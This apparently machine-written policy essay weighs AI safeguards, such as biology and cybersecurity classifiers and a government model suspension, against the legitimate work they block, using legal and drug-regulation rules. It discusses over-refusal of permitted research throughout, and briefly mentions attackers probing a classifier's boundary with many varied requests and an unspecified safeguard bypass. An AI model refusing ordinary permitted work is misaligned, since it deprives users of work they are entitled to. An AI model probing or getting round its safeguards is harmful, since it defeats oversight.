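The courts have never said how large F should be, and HSE has no formula for it. Its inspectors use rules of thumb from evidence that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. F is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats these figures but stresses that the judgment is mainly qualitative.

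HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE thinks multiplying this value by a factor above 10 is unlikely to be warranted, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

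A company that pays for a safety measure usually also estimates its benefits, and it can list the costs much more easily than it can count accidents that haven't happened. The factor corrects for the resulting bias against the measure. It also reflects that the company imposes the risk on other people. With the invented classifier, a factor of 3 still favours the loose setting. At a factor of 10, one dangerous answer counts as much as 50,000 harmless ones, and the two settings score equally.

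HSE's rule needs changes before anyone could use it for AI, because it counts only the company's own costs. Costs to members of the public "should not be counted". Anthropic could therefore include subscriptions it lost because of its biology block, but not a virologist's lost month of work. Excluding public costs makes sense for a guard rail in a factory, where the firm bears nearly all the cost, but users bear much of the cost of an AI safeguard.

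Uncertainty also favours restriction. HSE warns that estimates of rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and expects companies to use cautious figures or show that the cost is still excessive after allowing for the error. For a biology safeguard, the cautious figure might be the $17 billion at the top of the range. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to keep the safeguard unless it cost more than $170 billion a year, and almost no safeguard would cost that much.

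ONR expects companies to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks, and this part of the British approach suits AI well. A refusal that leaves a security flaw open creates such a risk, and that risk should count against the safeguard's benefit before anyone applies the factor.

The rule is being challenged in Britain too. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) quotes a 2011 opinion from the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 a government taskforce proposed replacing the test with one of what is proportionate. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for nearly identical wording. In March 2026 the government promised to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. It also plans to let ONR consider national security, the climate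 and economic growth. ONR currently can't consider nuclear power's wider benefits to society, so it is in much the same position as an AI safety team that measures only the hazard.

### Uplift only

Under an uplift-only rule, a developer restricts only what attackers can't already get elsewhere. The reasoning is hard to fault for a single decision, because blocking an answer available from a free model makes the system less useful to users and barely slows an attacker.

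In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework stating that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

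Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The obvious objection is that it encourages companies to keep lowering their standards. If each new release increases the total risk by 5% compared with what is already available, and everyone regards 5% as negligible, the risk nearly doubles after 14 releases. OpenAI's conditions help, because a company that makes its adjustment public has to defend it. But the laxest company still sets the standard for all of them if the others stay only slightly stricter.

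Measuring uplift against a fixed baseline would stop this ratchet, but it would overstate the danger. Anthropic does this in some tests, using the tools of 2023 as the baseline.

Anthropic has also relied on uplift to argue for its own models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This standard is demanding for a company with the most capable model, but it may require no safeguards from a company further behind.

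### A presumption of access

In a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist proposes that anyone who restricts AI should have to show that the technology's balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad, and that people should have access until then. US medicines law has a weaker version of this rule. The FDA must explain how each strict condition on a drug will reduce the danger, but the manufacturer must first prove that the drug is safe and effective.

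A developer has the traffic data, the test results and the power to change the safeguard, so it can produce evidence far more easily than the users it blocks. Those users are scattered, and many don't know what they have lost. If the burden of proof were on them, a bad restriction could last for decades.

Before turning on the invented classifier, the developer would have to show that preventing one dangerous answer is worth losing about 510 harmless ones, the number lost for each dangerous request stopped on the loose setting. For a new kind of attack, the first good evidence might be the attack itself. That is a serious problem in biology but a much smaller one where mistakes are easy to reverse.

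### What the laws and codes require

Unlike US medicines law, none of the four main AI texts requires anyone to weigh the benefits that users lose.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its commitment on accepting risk (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), companies promise to set criteria and determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" before deciding whether to proceed. This puts catastrophe first and leaves the threshold largely to the developer. A company could include lost benefits in its criteria, since people accept more risk from useful things, but the commitment doesn't require it to.

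California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It has no test for excessive restriction, but it does have an uplift rule, which excludes from the definition information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because other AI models don't count as sources, a rival's careless release can't lower the standard. This guards against a race to the bottom, but it could also make a developer treat an answer as dangerous even when every competitor's model provides it.

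New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring developers to weigh risks against benefits. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the activity, so a developer might have defended a release by pointing to its benefits. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's transparency law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

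The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are ways of checking that a company follows its own rules, whatever exchange rate those rules imply.

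Company policies supplement these texts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards because of a rival, its legal duties would stay the same.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Hazard targeted | Capability lost | Measure of the loss | Reversible? | Who chose |
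|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | Expert knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | Much of virology and computer security | MMLU, later boundary questions | Yes, if the developer keeps the original model | Researchers |
| Filtered training data | Hazardous biology papers and web pages | Probably some virology | General tests that left virology out | Only by further training | Researchers |
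| Fable 5's biology block | Help with biological weapons | Nearly all biology help, later mainly professional research | Fallbacks, averaged over all users | Yes, within weeks | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity block | Exploits and break-ins | Penetration testing and some ordinary coding | False positives and a coding benchmark | Yes | Anthropic |
| June 2026 order | Foreign misuse of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models, for everyone | None | Yes, after 18 days for Fable 5 | US Commerce Department |
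| Natalizumab's suspension | A rare brain infection | An effective MS drug | Relapses and disability in trials | Sales resumed, but lasting disability remained | The manufacturer, then the FDA |
| Clozapine's pharmacy check | A dangerous fall in white blood cells | Treatment for some severely ill patients | Exceptions granted and doctors' testimony | Yes, after more than 35 years | FDA |

The two drug cases have the best measures of loss and the slowest reversals. In the AI cases, most measures were averages that hide losses in a specialist field, and the Commerce Department, which removed the most capability, apparently did not measure the loss.

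### Six rules applied to four cases

In the next table, "keep" means the rule supports the restriction and "drop" means it doesn't. The RMU column assumes that a developer released only the unlearned version of Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights.

| Rule | RMU on Zephyr-7B | Fable 5's biology block | June 2026 order | Clozapine's pharmacy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss budget | Keep on MMLU, drop on boundary questions | Keep across all sessions, drop within biology | Drop | No verdict |
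| Equal weighing | Drop | Keep at launch, doubtful for research | Drop | Drop |
| Catastrophe first | Drop | Keep at launch, then narrow | Keep for a few days | Drop |
| Gross disproportion | Keep if only the developer's costs count | Keep | Keep for a few days | Drop |
| Uplift only | Drop | Keep only where Fable 5 leads | Drop | Drop |
| Presumption of access | Drop | Drop until Anthropic publishes better evidence | Drop | Drop |

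Using RMU to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr reduced the danger very little, because attackers could use other open models. The lost virology was also worth little, since the original model answered barely half of MMLU's introductory virology questions correctly, but so small a gain in safety doesn't justify even that loss. The gross disproportion rule would accept the removal only because it oddly counts the expense of an inexpensive training run and ignores the answers users lose. For a leading model, the reduction in danger and the loss of capability would both be much larger, and the verdict could change under every rule.

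The rules' results differ most for the biology block. Anthropic reported no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, so a 5% cap on affected sessions would have allowed the block used at launch. A 5% cap on the share of biology questions refused would have ruled it out, since Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of them.

Equal weighing and gross disproportion lead to different decisions about professional research. In the earlier example of a safeguard that blocks 100 million harmless requests a year, equal weighing could justify an average loss of at most $170 per request. Gross disproportion with a factor of 10 raises that limit to $1,700, which is more than a researcher's lost day is worth. Somebody who accepts the most alarming forecasts would therefore block the researcher under gross disproportion, the rule in British safety law, but not under equal weighing, unless research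 requests were more dangerous than average.

An uplift-only rule would have allowed school biology from the first day and blocked tasks where Fable 5 was well ahead of other models until those models caught up. A catastrophe-first rule would have allowed the broad block at launch but required Anthropic to look for a narrower one, as it did in August.

**The June order.** The order removed everything the two models could do, so it would exceed any reasonable loss budget. Under the other rules, it has to be compared with sending only security requests to a weaker model. In the earlier invented figures, a full suspension cost $18 million over 18 days and removed the last tenth of the danger. Under equal weighing, the suspension would be justified only if the total danger was at least $180 million, such as a 10% chance of an attack costing $1.8 billion. If danger counted 10 times as much as lost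 capability, a 1% chance of that attack would be enough.

An official could have believed in a 1% chance on June 12, but would have struggled to after Anthropic's tests on weaker models. The uplift-only rule also counts against the order, since Anthropic argued on the evening of June 12 that the capability was "widely available from other models". The order would also fail under a presumption of access, because Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

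**Clozapine.** Five rules support the FDA's decision to end the check. The fixed budget can't be applied, because nobody counted the patients whose doctors avoided the drug. Under gross disproportion, a check can be worth keeping even if its drawbacks are several times its benefit. But the deaths of untreated patients count as a risk that the check creates, so if they outnumber the deaths it prevents, the check has no net benefit and the rule doesn't support keeping it.

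The agreement applies to 2025. In 1989, doctors knew much less about how clozapine affects white blood cells, so either the catastrophe-first rule or the gross-disproportion rule could have supported strict control.

### Why the verdicts differ

The estimated size of the hazard usually matters more than the choice of rule. Moving from equal weighing to the strictest British factor changes the acceptable loss tenfold, while varying the assumptions about a biology safeguard within a defensible range changes it 2,500-fold. People who argue over whether to use a factor of 3 or 10 may actually disagree about how likely an attack is. The rules gave the same answer for clozapine largely because the FDA had 20 years of data and the possible harm to each patient had a limit.

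The measure of loss can also matter more than the factor. In one test, RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 1.1 points on MMLU and by 51 points on boundary questions, a 46-fold difference. The choice of measure affects a fixed budget most, because the developer looks at nothing else under that rule. A company that wanted to keep a safeguard could choose MMLU, the broader test, without falsifying anything. This is harder under equal weighing, because the developer has to say what the lost answers were worth to the people who wanted them.

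The catastrophe-first rule gives extreme outcomes extra weight by design, while under equal weighing the extra weight comes from the forecast. Assuming that one epidemic in 100 kills 100 million people multiplied the average death toll by 11, about as much as the strictest British factor would. A developer who included those rare epidemics in the average and then also applied a factor of 10 would multiply the acceptable loss by about 110. There may be good reasons for each adjustment, but anyone who makes both should check that they aren't counting the same concern twice.

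When evidence is missing or private, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under gross disproportion, the company has to show that a safeguard removes far too much capability, so the safeguard stays if there is doubt. A presumption of access resolves doubt in the user's favour instead. Anthropic has been on both sides. In June it told the government that any power to block a model should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Biologists have asked Anthropic for much the same thing, and it still hasn't published the miss rate of its biology classifier.

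## Who bears the cost, and who should

All six rules set how much capability to give up in total, but not how the loss is divided among users. A safeguard could satisfy all six and still impose most of the loss on a few thousand virologists.

### Who loses and who gains

Professional biologists lose the most. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but its *Expanding our support for scientists* said researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

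The revision of Fable 5's biology block that month also helped some users far more than others. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that fallbacks of all kinds fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, but by only 7% on its platform for developers building their own tools. Many of the platform's fallbacks may have been unrelated to biology, but the people getting them gained very little.

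Security staff outside the access programs are in a similar position. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

Patients may wait longer for treatments, though nobody has counted the delays. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. If design takes one year of a ten-year project, that would save at most 11 months, because clinical trials would take as long as before. For a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, an 11-month delay would mean about 900 more deaths. The loss would be much smaller if the laboratory could pass the vetting or do nearly as well with another model.

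Developers lose customers who get tired of refusals, but they gain from their safeguards, since a company whose model helped cause an epidemic might not survive.

Removing a hazard protects nearly everyone, including people who never use AI. By one of the earlier estimates, a single developer's biology safeguard is worth $680 million a year, or about eight cents for each of eight billion people. If 100,000 researchers bore a loss of the same size, each would lose $6,800.

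### How vetting moves the loss

Trusted access gives the capability back to people who can prove who they are and what they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a block costs 1,000 honest professionals $2,000 each a year in lost work, or $2 million in total. A vetting program then admits 800 of them, who each spend $300 in time and paperwork to apply. The total falls to $640,000, but the 200 who are left out bear more than three fifths of it, and they now compete with 800 colleagues who have the better model.

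Vetting also changes the break-even calculation, because a request from a verified professional should be less likely to be harmful than one from the public. A developer can therefore answer more of these professionals' requests for the same expected harm. Some risk remains, because an attacker can forge documents or take over a verified account.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs

Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026 and merged it with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to Mythos. The table is based on the program's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

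| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

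Company tests show that how much capability users lose depends heavily on their access tier. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic ran simulated multistage attacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time and stopped Defense Access in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped Red Team Access, which completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same success rate as a model with no safeguards. A penetration tester admitted to that tier therefore regains all the capability the safeguards removed for this kind of work.

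Members also give up some privacy, because they have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets the default retention period at 30 days for all Mythos models. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for now, and Anthropic is building a system that will let eligible customers store the data in infrastructure they control. Until that system is ready, a firm that has promised clients that no outsider will keep their data may have to stay with the public models.

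Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that, by Anthropic's count, about 50 participants joined the project at first and another 150 later, from more than 15 countries. The later group worked in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare.

The Life Sciences Verification Program started more narrowly. R&D World described it as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, with the US government as a partner. In late August Anthropic said it had enrolled its first participants, without saying how many. Life scientists could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released in November. The program gives "verified life sciences organizations" access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development, so it is not obvious how a biologist without an employer would qualify.

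OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. The models then give members more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse anything linked to weapons. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

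OpenAI's security program, Trusted Access for Cyber, also admits individuals. In a post on bubbles.town, one enrolled user described Anthropic's program as similar. Security firms can also apply to become OpenAI partners and build approved capabilities into their products or use them in services for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services and for some defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

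### Who cannot get through

Some requirements are much harder on small organisations. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for a year and have at least two testers with offensive security certificates. A self-employed tester with one certificate could do the work just as well and still not qualify. All applicants for this tier must also run background checks and control their staff's devices and network connections. If that cost a hypothetical $15,000 a year, a team of 75 would pay $200 a head and a firm of two would pay $7,500.

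Foreign applicants can face an obstacle that they cannot remove by supplying documents. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest researcher in a country that raises such concerns can do nothing to reduce them.

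Critics can fairly say that such programs favour large institutions. The best reply is that a flaw in widely used software endangers millions of people, so giving the tools to its maker protects more people than giving them to a small consultancy. Large organisations are also easier to identify and hold responsible. Defense Access is open to small hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers, with a target of two days. In cybersecurity, the exclusion therefore mostly affects offensive work.

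The number of unfixed flaws is another reason not to overstate the loss. Todd cites an analysis of Anthropic's public record, which listed 2,736 of the company's 26,153 findings and marked only 202 as fixed. Another person who only finds flaws would add to that backlog, so excluding them does less damage than excluding someone who would have repaired the flaws.

These replies are weaker in biology. A service agreement with OpenAI proves that a laboratory is a customer, not that it handles pathogens safely. A small laboratory may also be the only one working on a neglected disease, in which case no larger institution's access would make up for the loss.

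Admission also has commercial value. The security company Secure.com used its acceptance as a selling point in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*. In biology, the company deciding whom to admit may also compete with applicants. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology work now goes beyond computer studies. There is no evidence that Anthropic has rejected anyone to protect its own drug program, but a rejected rival would have to take the company's word that this wasn't the reason.

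### Who pays for a blocked request

The same problem arises when some customers pay a small charge for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that, as of September 2026, the company charged for a request blocked before any output if the block came from its classifier for biology, frontier model development or distillation (extracting a model's reasoning). It did not charge for such blocks by other classifiers, such as the one for cybersecurity. When a blocked request falls back to an Opus model, the customer also pays for the Opus answer, less a credit for part of the repeated processing.

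Anthropic says it charges for refusals in some categories to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Attackers can find a classifier's boundary by sending it thousands of slightly different requests, and free refusals would make that cheaper. The company adds that these categories have the lowest false-positive rates.

Charging for blocked requests does little to deter attackers. At Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, a 500-token probe costs half a cent, and 10,000 probes cost $50. The charge rises with the length of the request, and honest scientific requests are often long. A biologist who attaches 200,000 tokens of papers and data pays $2 when the request is blocked, as much as an attacker pays for 400 probes.

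Because so few requests are dangerous, most of the people blocked may not be attackers even when the false-positive rate is low, although attackers may send many requests each. The rate also leaves out the vaccine researcher who is blocked because their question falls within a restricted topic.

Charging for blocks also slightly weakens the company's reason to reduce them. It would be fairer to waive the charge for customers who have verified their identity or have a long record of harmless use, and keep it for new and anonymous accounts. Anthropic says it is adding account trust signals to its safeguards, so it has some of the information it would need to do this.

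### Four principles for dividing the cost

The first answer is that whoever creates a risk should pay for it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted this as the "polluter pays" principle in 1972. Applied to AI, it suggests that the developer should pay, because it chose to release a model that could help attackers. Attackers create more of the risk, but they can't pay for an epidemic. On this view, the developer should fund the vetting and cover the charge for wrongly blocked requests. It is less clear that it should compensate biologists for lost work, since they wouldn't have had the model without the developer.

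The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which often means placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For classifier errors, that is the developer, because one improvement helps every user, while a user can only reword the request. For proof of identity, it may be the employer. A university already knows who works in its virology laboratory and what they are working on, while an AI company would have to find out. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system in which research institutions vouch for their members and are accountable for vetting them. The system would also screen the sequences a model generates and check for activity that doesn't fit a user's stated research.

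A third principle is that the people a restriction protects should compensate the people it restricts. When the British government slaughters healthy cattle to stop foot-and-mouth disease, it pays farmers the market value of the animals, because everyone else's herds benefit. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Nearly everyone benefits from a biology safeguard, so under this principle the compensation should come from public money. The objection is that a company may decide what to sell and owes nobody its product. Users who lost Fable 5 to a government order in June 2026 therefore had a better claim to public compensation than users blocked by Anthropic's own policy.

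The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a much less demanding test in separate papers in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Weighing harm and benefit equally amounts to applying this test, and most cost-benefit analysis uses it too. Its main advantage is that a government can make useful changes without first tracing and paying every loser.

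Hicks later defended the test by arguing that people who lose from one change will probably gain from others, so almost everyone is better off in the long run. That defense is weak for AI safeguards, because virologists lose each time a developer tightens its biology block. The test also usually measures losses by what people would pay to avoid them, so a drug company's delay counts for more than an equally serious delay at a poor laboratory. Kaldor and Hicks give a good reason to adopt a safeguard whose benefits exceed the losses it causes, but not a good reason to leave those losses with the people who happen to suffer them.

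### A levy that pays for injuries

The United States already spreads the cost of vaccine injuries across the people who get vaccinated. Vaccines protect almost everybody and seriously injure a very small number of people. By the mid-1980s, people were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three American manufacturers had left the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a law creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

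A tax on each dose of a covered vaccine pays for the program. The rate is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The manufacturer pays the tax and passes it on in the price, and the money goes into a trust fund. The first rates varied with each vaccine's estimated risk, from six cents for one vaccine to $4.56 for the whooping cough combination. Congress replaced them with the flat rate in 1997.

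An injured person files a claim with a federal court but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury if the injury is listed in a table and appeared within a set time. Otherwise, the person has to prove the connection. The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, and usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if a reasonable claim fails. It has paid out more than $5 billion. In return, manufacturers got broad protection from lawsuits.

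Many of the program's claims take years to resolve, and the 1986 law capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, though prices have roughly tripled since then. Still, the program spares a few families a ruinous loss, and hardly anyone notices the charge that funds it.

AI developers could pay a similar levy on their revenue. As an invented example, a 1% levy on $1 billion in revenue would raise $10 million, enough for 20,000 identity checks at $500 each. Paying for lost research would be much harder than paying for injuries, which doctors can diagnose, because nobody can establish what a scientist would have discovered if a model had answered. A fund should therefore pay mainly to restore access, through vetting or supervised use of the full model. If the levy rose with a model's dangerous capabilities, it would also charge more to the companies that create more of the risk, as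 the original vaccine tax did.

### Remedies that could work now

**Companies should publish block rates by profession.** This would take little work and reveal losses that an average over all sessions hides. Companies usually don't know a user's profession, but Anthropic verifies that the principal investigators on its plan for scientists work at academic or nonprofit institutions. It could ask them for their field and report how often it blocks virologists, chemists and physicists. The figures should include every blocked request from a legitimate researcher, even when the classifier worked as intended. The gap between the 67% and 7% falls in fallbacks suggests the differences between professions would be large.

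**Users should be able to appeal, and appeals should have deadlines.** A user who thinks a block was a mistake can send feedback, which may improve the classifier later but doesn't get the user's question answered. A rejected applicant to the Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days, but the same company decides. An appeal to an outside reviewer would matter most in biology, where Anthropic has research interests of its own. The two-day target for Defense Access suggests that fast decisions are possible, and the delays in Red Team Access suggest that targets slip under high demand when missing them has no consequence. One useful consequence would be interim access, which applicants who qualify for a lower tier already get while they wait. Giving detailed reasons for a rejection could help impostors, but telling a firm that its registration number didn't match would help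 them very little.

**Governments should pay for vetting.** Each company now checks people separately, so a researcher who uses three companies' models may have to prove the same facts three times. A government could issue one credential that they all accept, and could vet independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. The FBI already screens people who work with the pathogens and toxins on the US select agent list. Such checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A government credential could also shut out foreigners even more firmly, unless countries recognised one another's credentials.

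**Waive fees.** Anthropic already offers up to $50,000 in credits per research project, and in July Anthropic (2026) invited applications for work on rare diseases. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects with security. But the safeguard still blocks a biologist who spends the credits on Fable, so free use of the public models doesn't restore the lost capability. For small firms and poor laboratories, it would help more to pay for the certificates, audits and security systems they need to qualify for access.

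If courts held developers liable for attacks that their models made possible, developers would have to count harm to strangers as their own cost. They would also block more, because nobody can sue them for withholding useful answers. Something similar happened with vaccines in the 1980s, when liability for injuries alone drove manufacturers to stop selling a product that saved far more people than it hurt. Liability for every lost answer would be unworkable, but developers could owe a fixed refund when they miss a deadline or when an appeal finds that they blocked a verified user by mistake. The refunds would be small, but they would give developers a financial reason to fix blocks that now cost them very little.
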